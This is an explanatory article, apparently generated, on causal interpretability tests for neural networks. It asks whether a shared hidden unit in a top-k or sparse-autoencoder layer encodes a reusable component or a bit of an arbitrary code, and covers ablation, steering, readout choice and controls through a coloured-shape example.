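# Causal tests for whether a shared hidden unit encodes a reusable component

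## Two things a shared unit can be: a component or a bit of a code

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what their numbers represent. The obvious way to start is to take one number at a time, collect the inputs that make it large, and label it by what those inputs share. Often they share nothing obvious, a problem called polysemanticity. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) counts polysemanticity as an obstacle to causal tests too, because changing such a number disturbs every concept it helps represent.

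Many inputs might activate the same hidden unit for two very different reasons. They may have something in common, such as the colour red, which the unit encodes in all of them. Or the unit may work like the third digit of a telephone number. Thousands of unrelated subscribers have a 7 there, and the 7 helps identify one of them only in combination with the other digits. Both kinds of sharing can produce the same activity, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the unit's value and observe how the rest of the network responds.

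### Units, top-k layers and interventions

A *unit* is one scalar activation in a hidden layer. Its fixed outgoing weights form a vector, which the unit adds to the layer's output in proportion to how active it is. A *shared unit* is active for many different inputs.

A *top-k layer* keeps its k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small language model out of such layers, each of which computes

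$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)) = \sum_{i \in S(x)} a_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input. Multiplying $x$ by $V_{\text{in}}$ gives every unit a score, ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest. $S(x)$ is the set of units it keeps, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $v_i$ is that unit's outgoing vector, one column of $V_{\text{out}}$. If four units score 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.1 and $k$ is 2, the layer outputs $1.5\,v_2 + 0.9\,v_3$. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, each layer has 8,192 units, and 8 are active at a time.

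*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent form of the rule, in which a unit survives if its score is at least as large as the k-th largest score in the layer. Whether a unit survives therefore depends on the other units' scores as well as its own. A surviving unit always adds the same vector, scaled up or down. It need not mean the same thing each time, though, because later layers receive only the sum, and what they do with one vector in it can depend on the others.

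Whether the architecture singles out individual units also matters. In some layers, one could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing what the network computes, so no single coordinate would be special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a layer's coordinates a privileged basis when something in the architecture breaks this rotational symmetry, and they argue that asking whether an individual neuron is interpretable makes sense only in such a basis. Top-k selection breaks the symmetry because it compares and zeroes individual units. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but doesn't force them to.

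Two interventions do most of the work in what follows.

*Ablation* replaces a unit's activation with a reference value. According to Cirillo and colleagues, this is usually zero, the average over a dataset, or the value that the same part of the network has on a different input. Korznikov and colleagues used zero. Their model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word in a story about a hungry boy looking for something to eat. When they zeroed 11 units they had identified as responsible, the probability fell to about a fifth of that.

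*Steering* means raising a unit's activation, or setting it to a chosen value, to see what the network does. In the same story, clamping a unit that tracks hunger to −5 times its activation sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder".

### Four codes for coloured shapes

The distinction between these two kinds of sharing predates language models. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several ways a few neurons, each either on or off, could represent shapes of different colours. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) reinterprets four of these codes. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen objects to represent.

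The local code has sixteen units, one for each kind of object, such as red circles or red squares. It is very flexible, though it looks wasteful. It can represent any set of objects at once, and a later unit that only sums weighted inputs can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. Olah notes that the other codes don't allow this.

Thorpe's semi-local code, which Olah calls compositional, has one unit per attribute. Four colours and four shapes need eight units. Each object turns on two of them, such as "red" and "circle" for a red circle, and each unit serves four objects. The code can be ambiguous when two objects appear together, because a red circle beside a blue square turns on the same four units as a blue circle beside a red square.

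A dense code needs only four units, because four on-off units have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, enough to give each object its own. Which pattern goes with which object is arbitrary. Each unit is on in half of the patterns, and the objects with those patterns generally share no colour or shape.

The mixed code also builds objects from a colour and a shape, but represents each attribute by a combination of units, so that green is one pair of units active together and square is another pair. Each unit then responds to a few attributes, and the thing with a stable meaning is the pair. (Components spread over several units need tests of their own.)

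Olah distinguishes two strategies that are conflated when these codes are ranked from "local" to "distributed" by how many units represent each object. *Composition* represents an object by combining separate features, while *superposition* represents more features than there are units by letting the features overlap. The compositional code uses only composition, and its features are colours and shapes. The dense code uses only superposition, and its features are whole objects, as in the local code.

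So the number of things a unit responds to is a poor guide to whether it is a component or a bit of a code. Roy (2012) makes this point in *A theory of the brain* with a 1981 model of reading, in which one layer of units stands for letters and the next for words. Each word involves several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words, which is the many-to-many pattern that textbooks give as the mark of a distributed code. Yet a letter unit always stands for the same letter. Thorpe, in a 1995 passage that Roy quotes, says the truly distributed case differs because one can't interpret a unit without knowing the state of the others.

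A *component unit* is a shared unit that carries the same attribute in every input that activates it, and that later layers use in the same way each time. A *code-bit unit* is a shared unit whose meaning depends on which other units are active with it. The "red" unit in the compositional code is a component unit, provided later layers use it as red. Any of the four units in an arbitrary dense code is a code-bit unit.

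### Why the two strategies compete

Olah gives a counting argument for why a network can't have the full benefit of both. A layer of m on-off units has 2^m patterns of activity, which he treats as a volume to allocate. If n features can appear in any combination, each of the 2^n subsets needs its own pattern, so n can be no larger than m. If the items never appear together, each needs only one pattern, and the layer has room for 2^m of them. Eight units can therefore hold 8 features that combine freely or 256 items that appear one at a time, though recovering the 256 items takes a nonlinear step.

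Real features mostly fall between these extremes. An object has one colour, so "red" and "green" rarely occur together, and the compositional code for coloured shapes uses only 16 of the 256 patterns that its eight units allow. Olah describes the unused patterns as holes in which a network can store other features in superposition, though this causes some confusion if the rare combinations occur. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that a maximally dense code suits items that never appear together, while a network that might need to represent all its items at once is better off with no superposition.

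Sparse activity by itself doesn't rule out an arbitrary code, because a few active units can still form many combinations. With 8 units and 2 active, there are 28 possible pairs. A layer in the model of Korznikov and colleagues, with 8,192 units and 8 active, has about 5 × 10²⁶ possible sets of active units.

There is some evidence that training can produce either kind of unit. Korznikov and colleagues profiled 20 randomly chosen units in their model, and each responded to a recognisable concept, such as planning verbs or loud noises. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a toy network that learned, through training alone, sparse codes over neurons close to those theorists had proposed for computing in superposition. The match is suggestive but not exact, and the network is very small, but the result makes code-like sharing more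 than a hypothetical possibility.

### The coloured-shape layer

Suppose, for example, that a top-k layer has eight units and k = 2. The units fall into two groups of four, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and exactly one unit from each group is active for every object. This gives 16 possible pairs, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. The sixteen objects are equally common, and an active unit always has activation 1.

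In the *aligned assignment* the A units follow colour and the B units follow shape:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | red circle | red square | red triangle | red star |
| **A2** | green circle | green square | green triangle | green star |
| **A3** | blue circle | blue square | blue triangle | blue star |
| **A4** | yellow circle | yellow square | yellow triangle | yellow star |

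The *scrambled assignment* gives the same sixteen objects to the same sixteen pairs in a different order:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | red circle | green square | blue triangle | yellow star |
| **A2** | green triangle | red star | yellow circle | blue square |
| **A3** | blue star | yellow triangle | red square | green circle |
| **A4** | yellow square | blue circle | green star | red triangle |

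In the scrambled grid, the colours form a Latin square, an arrangement in which each colour occurs once in every row and once in every column. The shapes form another. The two squares are orthogonal, which means that laying one over the other produces every colour-shape pair exactly once. As a result, each unit is active for four objects that all differ in colour and shape. You can't infer the colour or the shape from A1 alone, but if A1 and B1 are both active, the object is a red circle.

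The two layers have the same pattern of activity. In both, two of the eight units are active for every object. Each unit is active for 4 of the 16 objects, so knowing that it is active narrows the candidates from sixteen to four. Two units from the same group are never active together, and each A unit is active with each B unit for exactly one object. Without the names of the objects, the activation records of the two layers are indistinguishable, so counting how often a unit fires, or which units it fires with, cannot show whether it is a component or a bit of a code.

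A later unit can detect red in the aligned layer with a positive weight on A1 and zero weight on the other units, but no weighted sum with a threshold can detect red in the scrambled layer. The four red objects there use the pairs A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 and A4–B4, which include each unit once, so their four totals add up to the sum of all eight weights. The four green objects also include each unit once, so their totals have the same sum. The reds therefore can't all lie above a threshold while the greens all lie below it, and the network has to recognise pairs before it can recover colour.

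Readers can tell the aligned grid from the scrambled one by looking at the names, but only because the attributes are known in advance. Suppose the objects also differ in size, and the four that activate A1 in the scrambled grid are the small ones. If later layers use A1 to mean "small", A1 is a component unit, and it looked scrambled only because the observer was thinking about colour and shape. A unit can also look like a component without being one. If the network uses the aligned layer only to give each object an arbitrary name, it can treat red circles and red squares as unrelated, and then nothing downstream uses A1 as red. The definition of a component unit therefore includes downstream use.

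### Why the answer matters

Component units can be understood one at a time. In the aligned layer, eight short statements ("A1 is red", "B3 is triangle") explain all sixteen objects. In a larger layer with ten groups of four units, one active in each, 40 statements would cover 4¹⁰ combinations, a little over a million. If the units are bits of an arbitrary code, the shortest description is the full list of combinations. Olah considers this difference between linear growth in the number of features and exponential growth in volume critical to understanding networks at all. Elhage and colleagues likewise consider decomposability the most important property a representation can have. They call a representation decomposable if the meaning of each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others.

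The difference also affects what happens when someone edits the network. In the aligned layer, switching A1 off and A2 on turns red into green without changing the shape. In the scrambled layer, the same edit turns a red circle into a green triangle and a green square into a red star, so a label learned from the red circle would be wrong for the green square.

How often shared units in large networks are code bits is an open question. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that a code that uses a layer's capacity nearly optimally reuses each neuron for many concepts, so they expect networks that learn such a code to be very hard to interpret. They also point out that networks need redundancy to tolerate noise, which favors a less dense code. The networks they measured were neither fully redundant nor as dense as possible.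 But a redundant layer doesn't necessarily have component units, and they leave open whether redundancy makes a layer easier to interpret.

A label that predicts a unit's activity doesn't show that the unit encodes a component either. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 units from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess whether the unit would be active on new texts. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. This is good evidence that top-k units have describable triggers, but the description "red circles, green squares, blue triangles and yellow stars" would also score perfectly for A1 in the scrambled layer. Decoding an attribute is no more reliable a test. Olah shows this with the local code, where a linear classifier could predict "red" from the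 sixteen units even though none of them stands for red.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about features into six levels. The second level, decoding, requires reading a feature's value back accurately. The fifth, causal use, requires ablation or steering that changes the network's behaviour through the pathway named in the claim.

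## Setting up the test: contexts, readout, point of intervention and controls

Activation records can't show what a unit would do if someone changed it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved a general version of this for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features. Much of the published evidence on interventions comes from these features, which have the same role as units in a top-k layer.

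Natural inputs vary a model's activations in only some directions. Two models can behave identically on all those inputs and still react differently to a push in a new direction, so no statistic computed from natural inputs can determine the size, or even the sign, of that reaction. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four model–autoencoder pairs, predictions of the effect from activation statistics had the correct sign in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from gradients, which measure the model's local sensitivity.

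An experimenter therefore has to intervene, and must first decide which inputs to use, what output to measure, where in the layer to make the change, and what to compare the result with. A careless choice can make all units or none of them look like components.

### A full grid of contexts

Suppose an experimenter suspects that A1 stands for red and tests it only on circles. In the aligned layer, A1 is active for the red circle and for no other circle. The scrambled layer gives the same result. Its red circle activates A1, its green circle A3, its blue circle A4 and its yellow circle A2, so a later layer could read the colour of any circle from these units without error. The test reveals that A1 does not stand for red in the scrambled layer only when it includes other shapes, such as the green square, which also activates A1.

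Letting two attributes vary together is just as bad. If every red object in the test is a circle and every green one is a square, A1 and B1 in the aligned layer are always active together, and it is impossible to tell from the data which of them carries the colour. Crossing the attribute under test with the others, so that every colour appears with every shape, solves this. That takes 16 inputs here, or 48 if the objects also come in three sizes. When many attributes make the full grid too large, a sample in which every pair of values occurs is a reasonable substitute, though it can miss a unit whose effect depends on three attributes at once.

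In language models the attributes are properties of a text, and it's easy to hold one constant without noticing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses this problem for *activation patching*, which overwrites some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from a run on another input. Patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads can find the parts of a model that deal with the particular leader. It can't find the parts that make the answer a country, because both prompts call for a country. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for a first search, and a wide set of prompts that varies every variable in the hypothesis when confirming one. "This unit carries red whatever the shape" is a hypothesis about colour and shape, so both have to vary.

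Other differences between contexts only confound the comparison. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, and compared prompts within each group. If they had pooled the groups, differences in answer and length would typically have produced most of the apparent relation between a feature and the output. The equivalent precaution in the coloured-shape grid is to compare cells that differ in one property, such as red circle and red square, before comparing cells that differ in several.

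The grid should also include inputs on which the unit is barely active. The inputs that activate a unit most show only the top of its range, and what they have in common may be absent from inputs that activate it less. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested 300 features in each of four models, each feature on a mixture of strongly activating inputs, random inputs and inputs on which it was weak or silent. Zero ablation changes nothing on inputs where the unit is silent, so only steering can show what the unit would do there.

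Raw ablation effects are harder to compare when a unit is weakly active in some contexts, because removing it makes a bigger change where it was more active. Suppose removing a unit lowers some output by 3.0 in a context where its activation was 2.0, and by 0.6 where it was 0.4. The drops differ fivefold, but both come to 1.5 per unit of activation, as they would for a component unit with a linear effect. The experimenter can divide by the activation or compare only contexts in which the unit was about equally active.

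### Readouts on which every unit passes

The last layer of a classifier or language model usually computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each possible answer, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. An obvious readout for the coloured-shape layer has one logit for each of the 16 objects, equal to the sum of the activations of that object's two units. Given a red circle, both layers activate A1 and B1, so the red circle gets a logit of 2. The six other objects that use A1 or B1 get 1, and the remaining nine get 0.

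When A1 is removed, the logit for the red circle falls to 1 in both layers. In the aligned layer, the logits for the other three red objects fall to 0, while in the scrambled layer, those for the green square, blue triangle and yellow star fall to 0. In each layer, the same four logits fall by 1 whichever of A1's four objects the experimenter starts from. With this readout, the scrambled layer is the aligned layer with its objects renamed.

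Renaming the outputs reorders the entries of every effect vector in the same way, without changing the vectors' lengths or the angles between them. Any statistic built from lengths, angles or sums of effects therefore gives the two layers the same score. Distinguishing the layers requires a statistic that depends on whether the four objects on A1's row share a colour, as they do in one layer, or share nothing, as in the other.

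The object readout is also linear, and this alone would spoil the test. Write the logits as

$$\text{logits} = Wh + b$$

where $h$ is the list of unit activations, $W$ is a table of weights with one column $W_i$ for each unit, and $b$ is a constant. Setting unit $i$ to zero changes the logits by $-h_i W_i$. The other activations don't appear in this expression, so the effect per unit of activation is the same in every context. Removing units $i$ and $j$ together changes the logits by $-h_i W_i - h_j W_j$, exactly the sum of the separate changes. None of this depends on what the units mean. Someone could fill $W$ with random numbers and every unit would still have a perfectly consistent, perfectly additive effect.

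Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, proved the same thing for features. They kept or removed subsets of a model's 16 most active features at one position and measured the additivity residual, the share of variation in the output that the features' separate effects leave unexplained. The residual is zero if everything after the intervention computes a weighted sum plus a constant. In real models the typical residual was above zero in all 57 settings they examined, so the remaining layers were not linear. The residual fell from earlier to later layers in eight of nine comparisons. It fell equally often when they replaced the features with random rotations of the same directions, so part of the drop came from having less computation left to run. The effects of units close to the output will therefore tend to look additive whatever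 those units encode.

Many experiments use the logit of the correct answer as their readout, which can also hide the difference. Removing A1 lowers the correct object's logit by one point in every context, in both layers. But the correct answer is a red circle in one context and a green square in the next, so the readout changes with the context.

### A colour readout

Suppose the network has to report only the colour. The aligned layer can do this with a weighted sum, taking the red logit from A1, the green from A2 and so on. The scrambled layer can't, because no weighted sum with a threshold separates its red objects from its green ones, as shown earlier.

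The network therefore needs a nonlinear step between the units and the colours. The plainest design has a conjunction unit for each of the 16 pairs,

$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i + B_j - 1)$$

which is 1 when both units are active and 0 when only one or neither is. The red logit is then $c_{11}+c_{22}+c_{33}+c_{44}$, and each of the other colours likewise takes four conjunctions. Cleverer weights can get by with fewer than 16 hidden units, but every solution has to combine A units with B units before a nonlinearity.

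Removing A1 now has different consequences in the two layers:

| Aligned layer | Change in colour logits | Scrambled layer | Change in colour logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | red −1 | red circle | red −1 |
| red square | red −1 | green square | green −1 |
| red triangle | red −1 | blue triangle | blue −1 |
| red star | red −1 | yellow star | yellow −1 |

The aligned unit has the same effect vector in all four contexts, while the scrambled unit has four vectors at right angles to one another. The extra nonlinearity doesn't cause this difference. If the aligned layer also ran through 16 conjunction units, with each row feeding one colour, removing A1 would still lower red every time. Recording only the size of the change also fails to distinguish the two units, because it is 1 in all eight cases. The experimenter needs to record the whole vector, and its entries have to mean the same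 thing in every context.

A readout can also miss information that the network represents. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which compares language models with ideal statistical reasoners, describes an experiment in which prompts asked whether a value exceeded a threshold and the researchers scored the logits for "yes" and "no". Those scores didn't match the distribution that theory predicted, even though replacing the model's entire final-layer state with one from another run reproduced that run's output. The researchers attributed the mismatch to the form of the question. Swapping the whole layer is also a useful check before testing a single unit. If swapping it between a red circle and a green circle doesn't move the colour readout from red to green, a small effect from A1 is very little evidence about what A1 encodes.

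### Logits or probabilities

Softmax is nonlinear, so effects that add in logits can fail to add in probabilities. Suppose a network chooses only between "red" and "not red", and two units each add 2 to the logit in favour of red. If the logit without them is −4, the probability of red starts at 1.8%. Either unit alone raises it to 11.9%, and both together raise it to 50%. The separate gains add up to 20 percentage points, but the joint gain is 48, so the units appear to reinforce each other. If the logit starts at 0 instead, the probability is 50% with neither unit, 88.1% with either one and 98.2% with both. The separate gains add up to 76 points, but the joint gain is 48, so the same units appear redundant.

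Effects can also be additive in probability but not in logits. For example, two units might each raise a probability from 10% to 30% alone and to 50% together. In logits, each adds 1.35 alone, but the pair adds only 2.20.

In the simplified language model studied in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering adds an amount proportional to the steering strength to each answer's logit. This multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential factor before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. How many percentage points an answer gains depends heavily on its starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

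The choice of scale has affected published comparisons. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) patched parts of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to find where it recalls facts, and compared how strongly the effects concentrated on the last word-piece of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when measured with probability and 1.22 with the difference between two logits. With another way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

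Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each part of a language model adds its output to a running total, and the logits are close to a linear function of that total, so a part can add a fixed amount to a logit difference more easily than to a probability. This is a good reason to start with logits, but it also means that late layers will tend to pass an additivity test on logit differences whatever their units encode, so the choice of readout has to come first.

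Logits have weaknesses of their own. A change that merely damages the model can improve the logit difference by lowering a confident wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the logits of the individual answers as well. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference alongside logits, on the grounds that it always lies between −1 and 1 and is easier to compare across prompts. Someone who wants to report probabilities can still make the no-interaction prediction in logits. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), which studies the joint effect of two edits to a model's weights, does it this way:

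$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{a} + \ell_{b} - \ell_{0}$$

Here $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the logits after each edit alone, and $\ell_0$ are the logits with neither edit. Softmax is applied only after this sum, so the comparison with the real joint edit is between two probability distributions.

Statisticians have a similar problem when they ask whether a treatment works differently in different groups. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, one must modify the other's effect on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. So finding an interaction on some scale is weak evidence that a unit is a code bit. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results, then report how much the results change on the other scale.

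Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the values. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. Replacing A2 with A1, the swap described earlier, causes the same kind of reversal in the scrambled layer. It raises the red logit when B1 is on and lowers it when B2 is on. In the aligned layer, it raises the red logit in every column. A reversal is much stronger evidence of a code bit than a difference in the size of the effect.

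### Before or after the selection step

In a top-k layer, an experimenter can change a unit's score before the layer selects which units stay active, or change its activation afterwards, and the two interventions can give very different results. Suppose the activations in the aligned layer can vary, and a blue square gives the blue unit a score of 1.0, the square unit 0.8 and the other six units 0.1 each. With k = 2, the blue and square units stay active.

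Adding 1.5 to red before selection raises its score to 1.6. Red and blue now have the two largest scores, so the layer switches square off, and the object has two colours and no shape. Adding 1.5 to red after selection makes red active but leaves blue at 1.0 and square at 0.8.

Removal has a similar complication. If the experimenter sets blue's score to zero before selection, one of the units at 0.1 takes its place, whereas doing so after selection leaves only square active. A replacement at 0.1 changes little, but one at 0.7 would add nearly as much as square does, and the experimenter might mistake its effect for blue's.

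An intervention before selection can therefore make a component unit look like a code bit. On a blue square with scores of 1.0 for blue and 0.8 for square, raising red displaced square. Had the scores been 0.8 for blue and 1.0 for square, it would have displaced blue and produced a clean red square. The red unit contributes the same vector to the layer's output in both cases, but the output differs because a different unit is dropped. The effect is also discontinuous. With the original scores, adding 0.6 to red's score changes nothing, while adding 0.75 takes red's activation from 0 to 0.85 and square's from 0.8 to 0.

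*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) notes that no input can activate more than k units at once. The main objection to steering after selection is that an extra unit puts the layer in a state it never reaches on its own, so later layers may respond oddly. Swapping avoids this problem because setting blue to 0 and red to 1.0 after selection keeps the number of active units at two.

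Takahashi and colleagues steered a model that keeps 64 neurons active, and they intervened before the model selected those 64. They added between 5 and 30 to one neuron's score at every position in the text, and the model wrote about work, numbers or history depending on the neuron. These examples show that the neurons can direct the text, but they don't separate a neuron's own contribution from the effect of displacing another neuron from the 64.

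Later top-k layers also select features, so intervening after one selection step doesn't fully avoid the problem. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zeroed single features in five pairs of top-k autoencoders attached to neighbouring layers of small language models. Zeroing a feature changed the set of active features in the next autoencoder in 74–89% of cases, and even a 10% reduction did so in 19–25%. When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for 73–84% of the total squared change in activation. In a comparable pair without a top-k rule, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

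These figures probably overstate the disturbance inside the language models. The autoencoder only describes the model's state, and the features that entered and left implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's actual change. The part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct cancelled the excess. In a network whose own layers use a top-k rule, the selection is part of the computation and there is no unreconstructed part to cancel its effect, so later selection steps could well be a larger source of context dependence there, though this would need measuring.

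A component unit is defined by what later layers do with its contribution, so the main test should intervene after selection, with the other active units held fixed. Ma and colleagues intervened this way, subtracting a feature's contribution and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Repeating the test before selection then shows how much competition among units for places adds to the effect.

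### Controls

A unit's consistent effect is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent the effects of other units are. The most useful control is a set of random units matched to the tested unit for how often and how strongly they fire. In the coloured-shape layer, B1 matches A1 exactly, because both are active for four objects with activation 1. In the aligned layer, with colour read directly from the A units, removing A1 from a red circle lowers the red logit by 1, while removing B1 leaves it unchanged. In the scrambled layer, removing either unit lowers the red logit by 1, which shows that A1 has no special connection with colour there.

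Control features should be as active as the features being tested. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, added noise to features they had identified as responsible for recognising concepts such as "angry" in icons. At the strongest noise level, the prediction error, measured as negative log-likelihood, rose by 1.45 to 3.40. When they added the same level of noise to an equal number of random features outside the circuit, it rose by at most 0.0058. However, they did not match the random features for activation. Only 1,024 of the 49,152 features in each layer are active at a time, so many of the random ones may have been inactive. Equally active controls would have made the test harder to pass.

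Some units also have large effects for reasons unrelated to any attribute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that line up with the direction in which a model's activations vary most. In GPT-2, the 50 features ranked most important raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0966 on average when ablated. With the features along that direction excluded, the average increase for the top 50 was 0.0130. To handle a related problem, Duan compared only features with similar predicted effect sizes and checked that the main results held after adjusting statistically for effect size and natural activation level.

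One can also compare the units with arbitrary directions in the same space. Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the contributions of their 16 features, preserving their total and the space they span. The original features had a lower additivity residual than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject–verb agreement in one model, the residuals were 0.022 for the original features and 0.120 for the rotated ones. This comparison would also have revealed a linear readout, because both residuals would then have been zero.

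Shuffling the attribute labels shows how often a unit would match an attribute by chance. The experimenter keeps the measured effects fixed, randomly reassigns the colour labels among the 16 objects and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. There are 1,820 ways to choose four objects from 16, and in four of them all the objects have the same colour. A unit that responds to four random objects therefore has about a 0.2% chance of looking like a perfect colour unit. In a layer of 8,192 such units, about 18 would match by chance, so an experimenter who searches the whole layer has to correct for the number of units searched.

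Ding and colleagues used shuffled data to test whether the concepts most important in their circuits were also those that most often accompany the target word in image captions. In one setting, 14.1% of the target concepts passed the 5% significance threshold, but none did after correction for the number of tests. They also had people judge whether the intermediate concepts were specifically related to the target, as fire is to anger. The judges found such a relation for 74.6% of the real pairs and 22.9% of the mismatched ones.

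The labels have to stay fixed across contexts. When Ding and colleagues described features in a particular image, they allowed only labels for things present in that image, so a feature that responds to both red and circles would be labeled "red" in an image without circles. This is sensible for annotating an image, but it wouldn't work in a test for component units, because no context could contradict the label.

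The last control is to train the network several times from different random starting points, or seeds, because a result from one run doesn't establish what training usually produces. Li trained the same kind of autoencoder from several seeds and found that only 20% of feature directions in one run matched a single direction in another. Others matched only a combination of several. The most important features may be more stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that 77.5–96% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds when the dominant direction was excluded. If red has its own unit in one run and is spread over three units in the next, A1 can still be a component unit in the first, but the claim shouldn't extend to the architecture.

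### Attributes nobody has named

A unit that fails the test with a colour readout might still be a component unit for something else. A1 in the scrambled layer could encode "small", as in the earlier example, and testing with colour and shape would not reveal it. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it either, since that only shows that colour fits no better than chance.

People may not be able to name the missing attribute by looking at the inputs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) considers networks that link an object to its properties through arbitrary identifiers, similar to "person 2" on a form. A unit that carries part of such an identifier could have a regular use inside the network without corresponding to anything in the input or output.

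Held-out prediction avoids part of this problem because the experimenter does not have to say what A1 stands for. The experimenter measures A1's effect in some contexts and uses it to predict the effect in others. If later layers use A1 to mean "small", then removing it from a small red circle, a small green square and a small blue triangle should change the output in the same way, and those three measurements should predict the result for a small yellow star. The same procedure fails with the colour readout of the scrambled layer, because the three contexts show losses of red, green and blue, which give no basis for predicting a loss of yellow.

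The prediction still depends on the readout. If the network reports colour but never size, removing a unit for "small" may change nothing measurable. If the readout has one logit per object, the scrambled A1 passes the test, because removing it always lowers the same four logits. On the definition used here, "red circle, green square, blue triangle or yellow star" is then a genuine attribute for that network, because that is what the output layer uses A1 for. But this makes A1 a component only for naming objects, and gives no reason to expect it to behave consistently when the network has to report their colour.

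## Removing the unit: is the loss the same in every context?

If a unit encodes a reusable component, removing it should take away the same thing in every context. If removing A1 makes the network less confident that a circle is red, it should do the same for a square, a triangle and a star. Researchers use ablation (removing a unit) more than any other causal test, but they often record only one average score, which can hide a difference between contexts.

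### Procedure and scores

The experimenter takes each context in which the unit is active, records the readout, sets the unit to a reference value after the selection step, and records the readout again. The change is the effect vector $e_c$ for context $c$. With $C$ contexts there are $C$ such vectors, and two scores summarise how alike they are. The first is the mean cosine over all pairs of contexts:

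$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\frac{e_c\cdot e_{c'}}{\lVert e_c\rVert\,\lVert e_{c'}\rVert}$$

A cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It ignores their lengths. To include length, write each effect vector as the average vector plus a deviation, $e_c = \bar{e} + d_c$. The deviations add up to zero, so the squared lengths split cleanly:

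$$\sum_c \lVert e_c\rVert^2 = C\,\lVert \bar{e}\rVert^2 + \sum_c \lVert d_c\rVert^2$$

The term with $\bar{e}$ is the unit effect, which is the same in every context, and the term with $d_c$ is the unit-by-context interaction. The *unit share* is the unit effect divided by the total.

With the colour readout, removing A1 from the aligned layer changes the red, green, blue and yellow logits by (−1, 0, 0, 0) in all four contexts, so the mean cosine is 1 and the unit share is 100%. In the scrambled layer, the same removal gives (−1, 0, 0, 0) for the red circle, (0, −1, 0, 0) for the green square, and so on, so the mean cosine is 0. The average vector is (−¼, −¼, −¼, −¼), with a squared length of ¼, so the unit share is 25%. Any $C$ equally long vectors at right angles have a unit share of $1/C$, so 25% isn't evidence of a partial component here. With 100 contexts, such vectors would have a share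 of only 1%, so a share of 25% would be much stronger evidence.

The scores also depend on whether the average logit is subtracted first. Researchers often do this because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output. After this subtraction, the scrambled effects become (−¾, ¼, ¼, ¼) and its rearrangements, with a mean cosine of −⅓ and a unit share of 0. The aligned scores stay the same.

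Shuffling the labels gives the score expected by chance. The experimenter removes the active A unit for each of the 16 objects, then picks four of the 16 effects at random and scores them as if they belonged to one unit. Without the subtraction, the mean cosine averages 0.2, because two random objects share a colour with probability 3/15. Very few picks reach the aligned score of 1. The scrambled score of 0 is below the shuffled average because the grid is designed to give each unit four different colours, which happens in only 14% of random picks. An arbitrary code learned in training would probably score nearer 0.2 than 0, so 0.2 is the right baseline here.

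### Ablating word senses and image concepts

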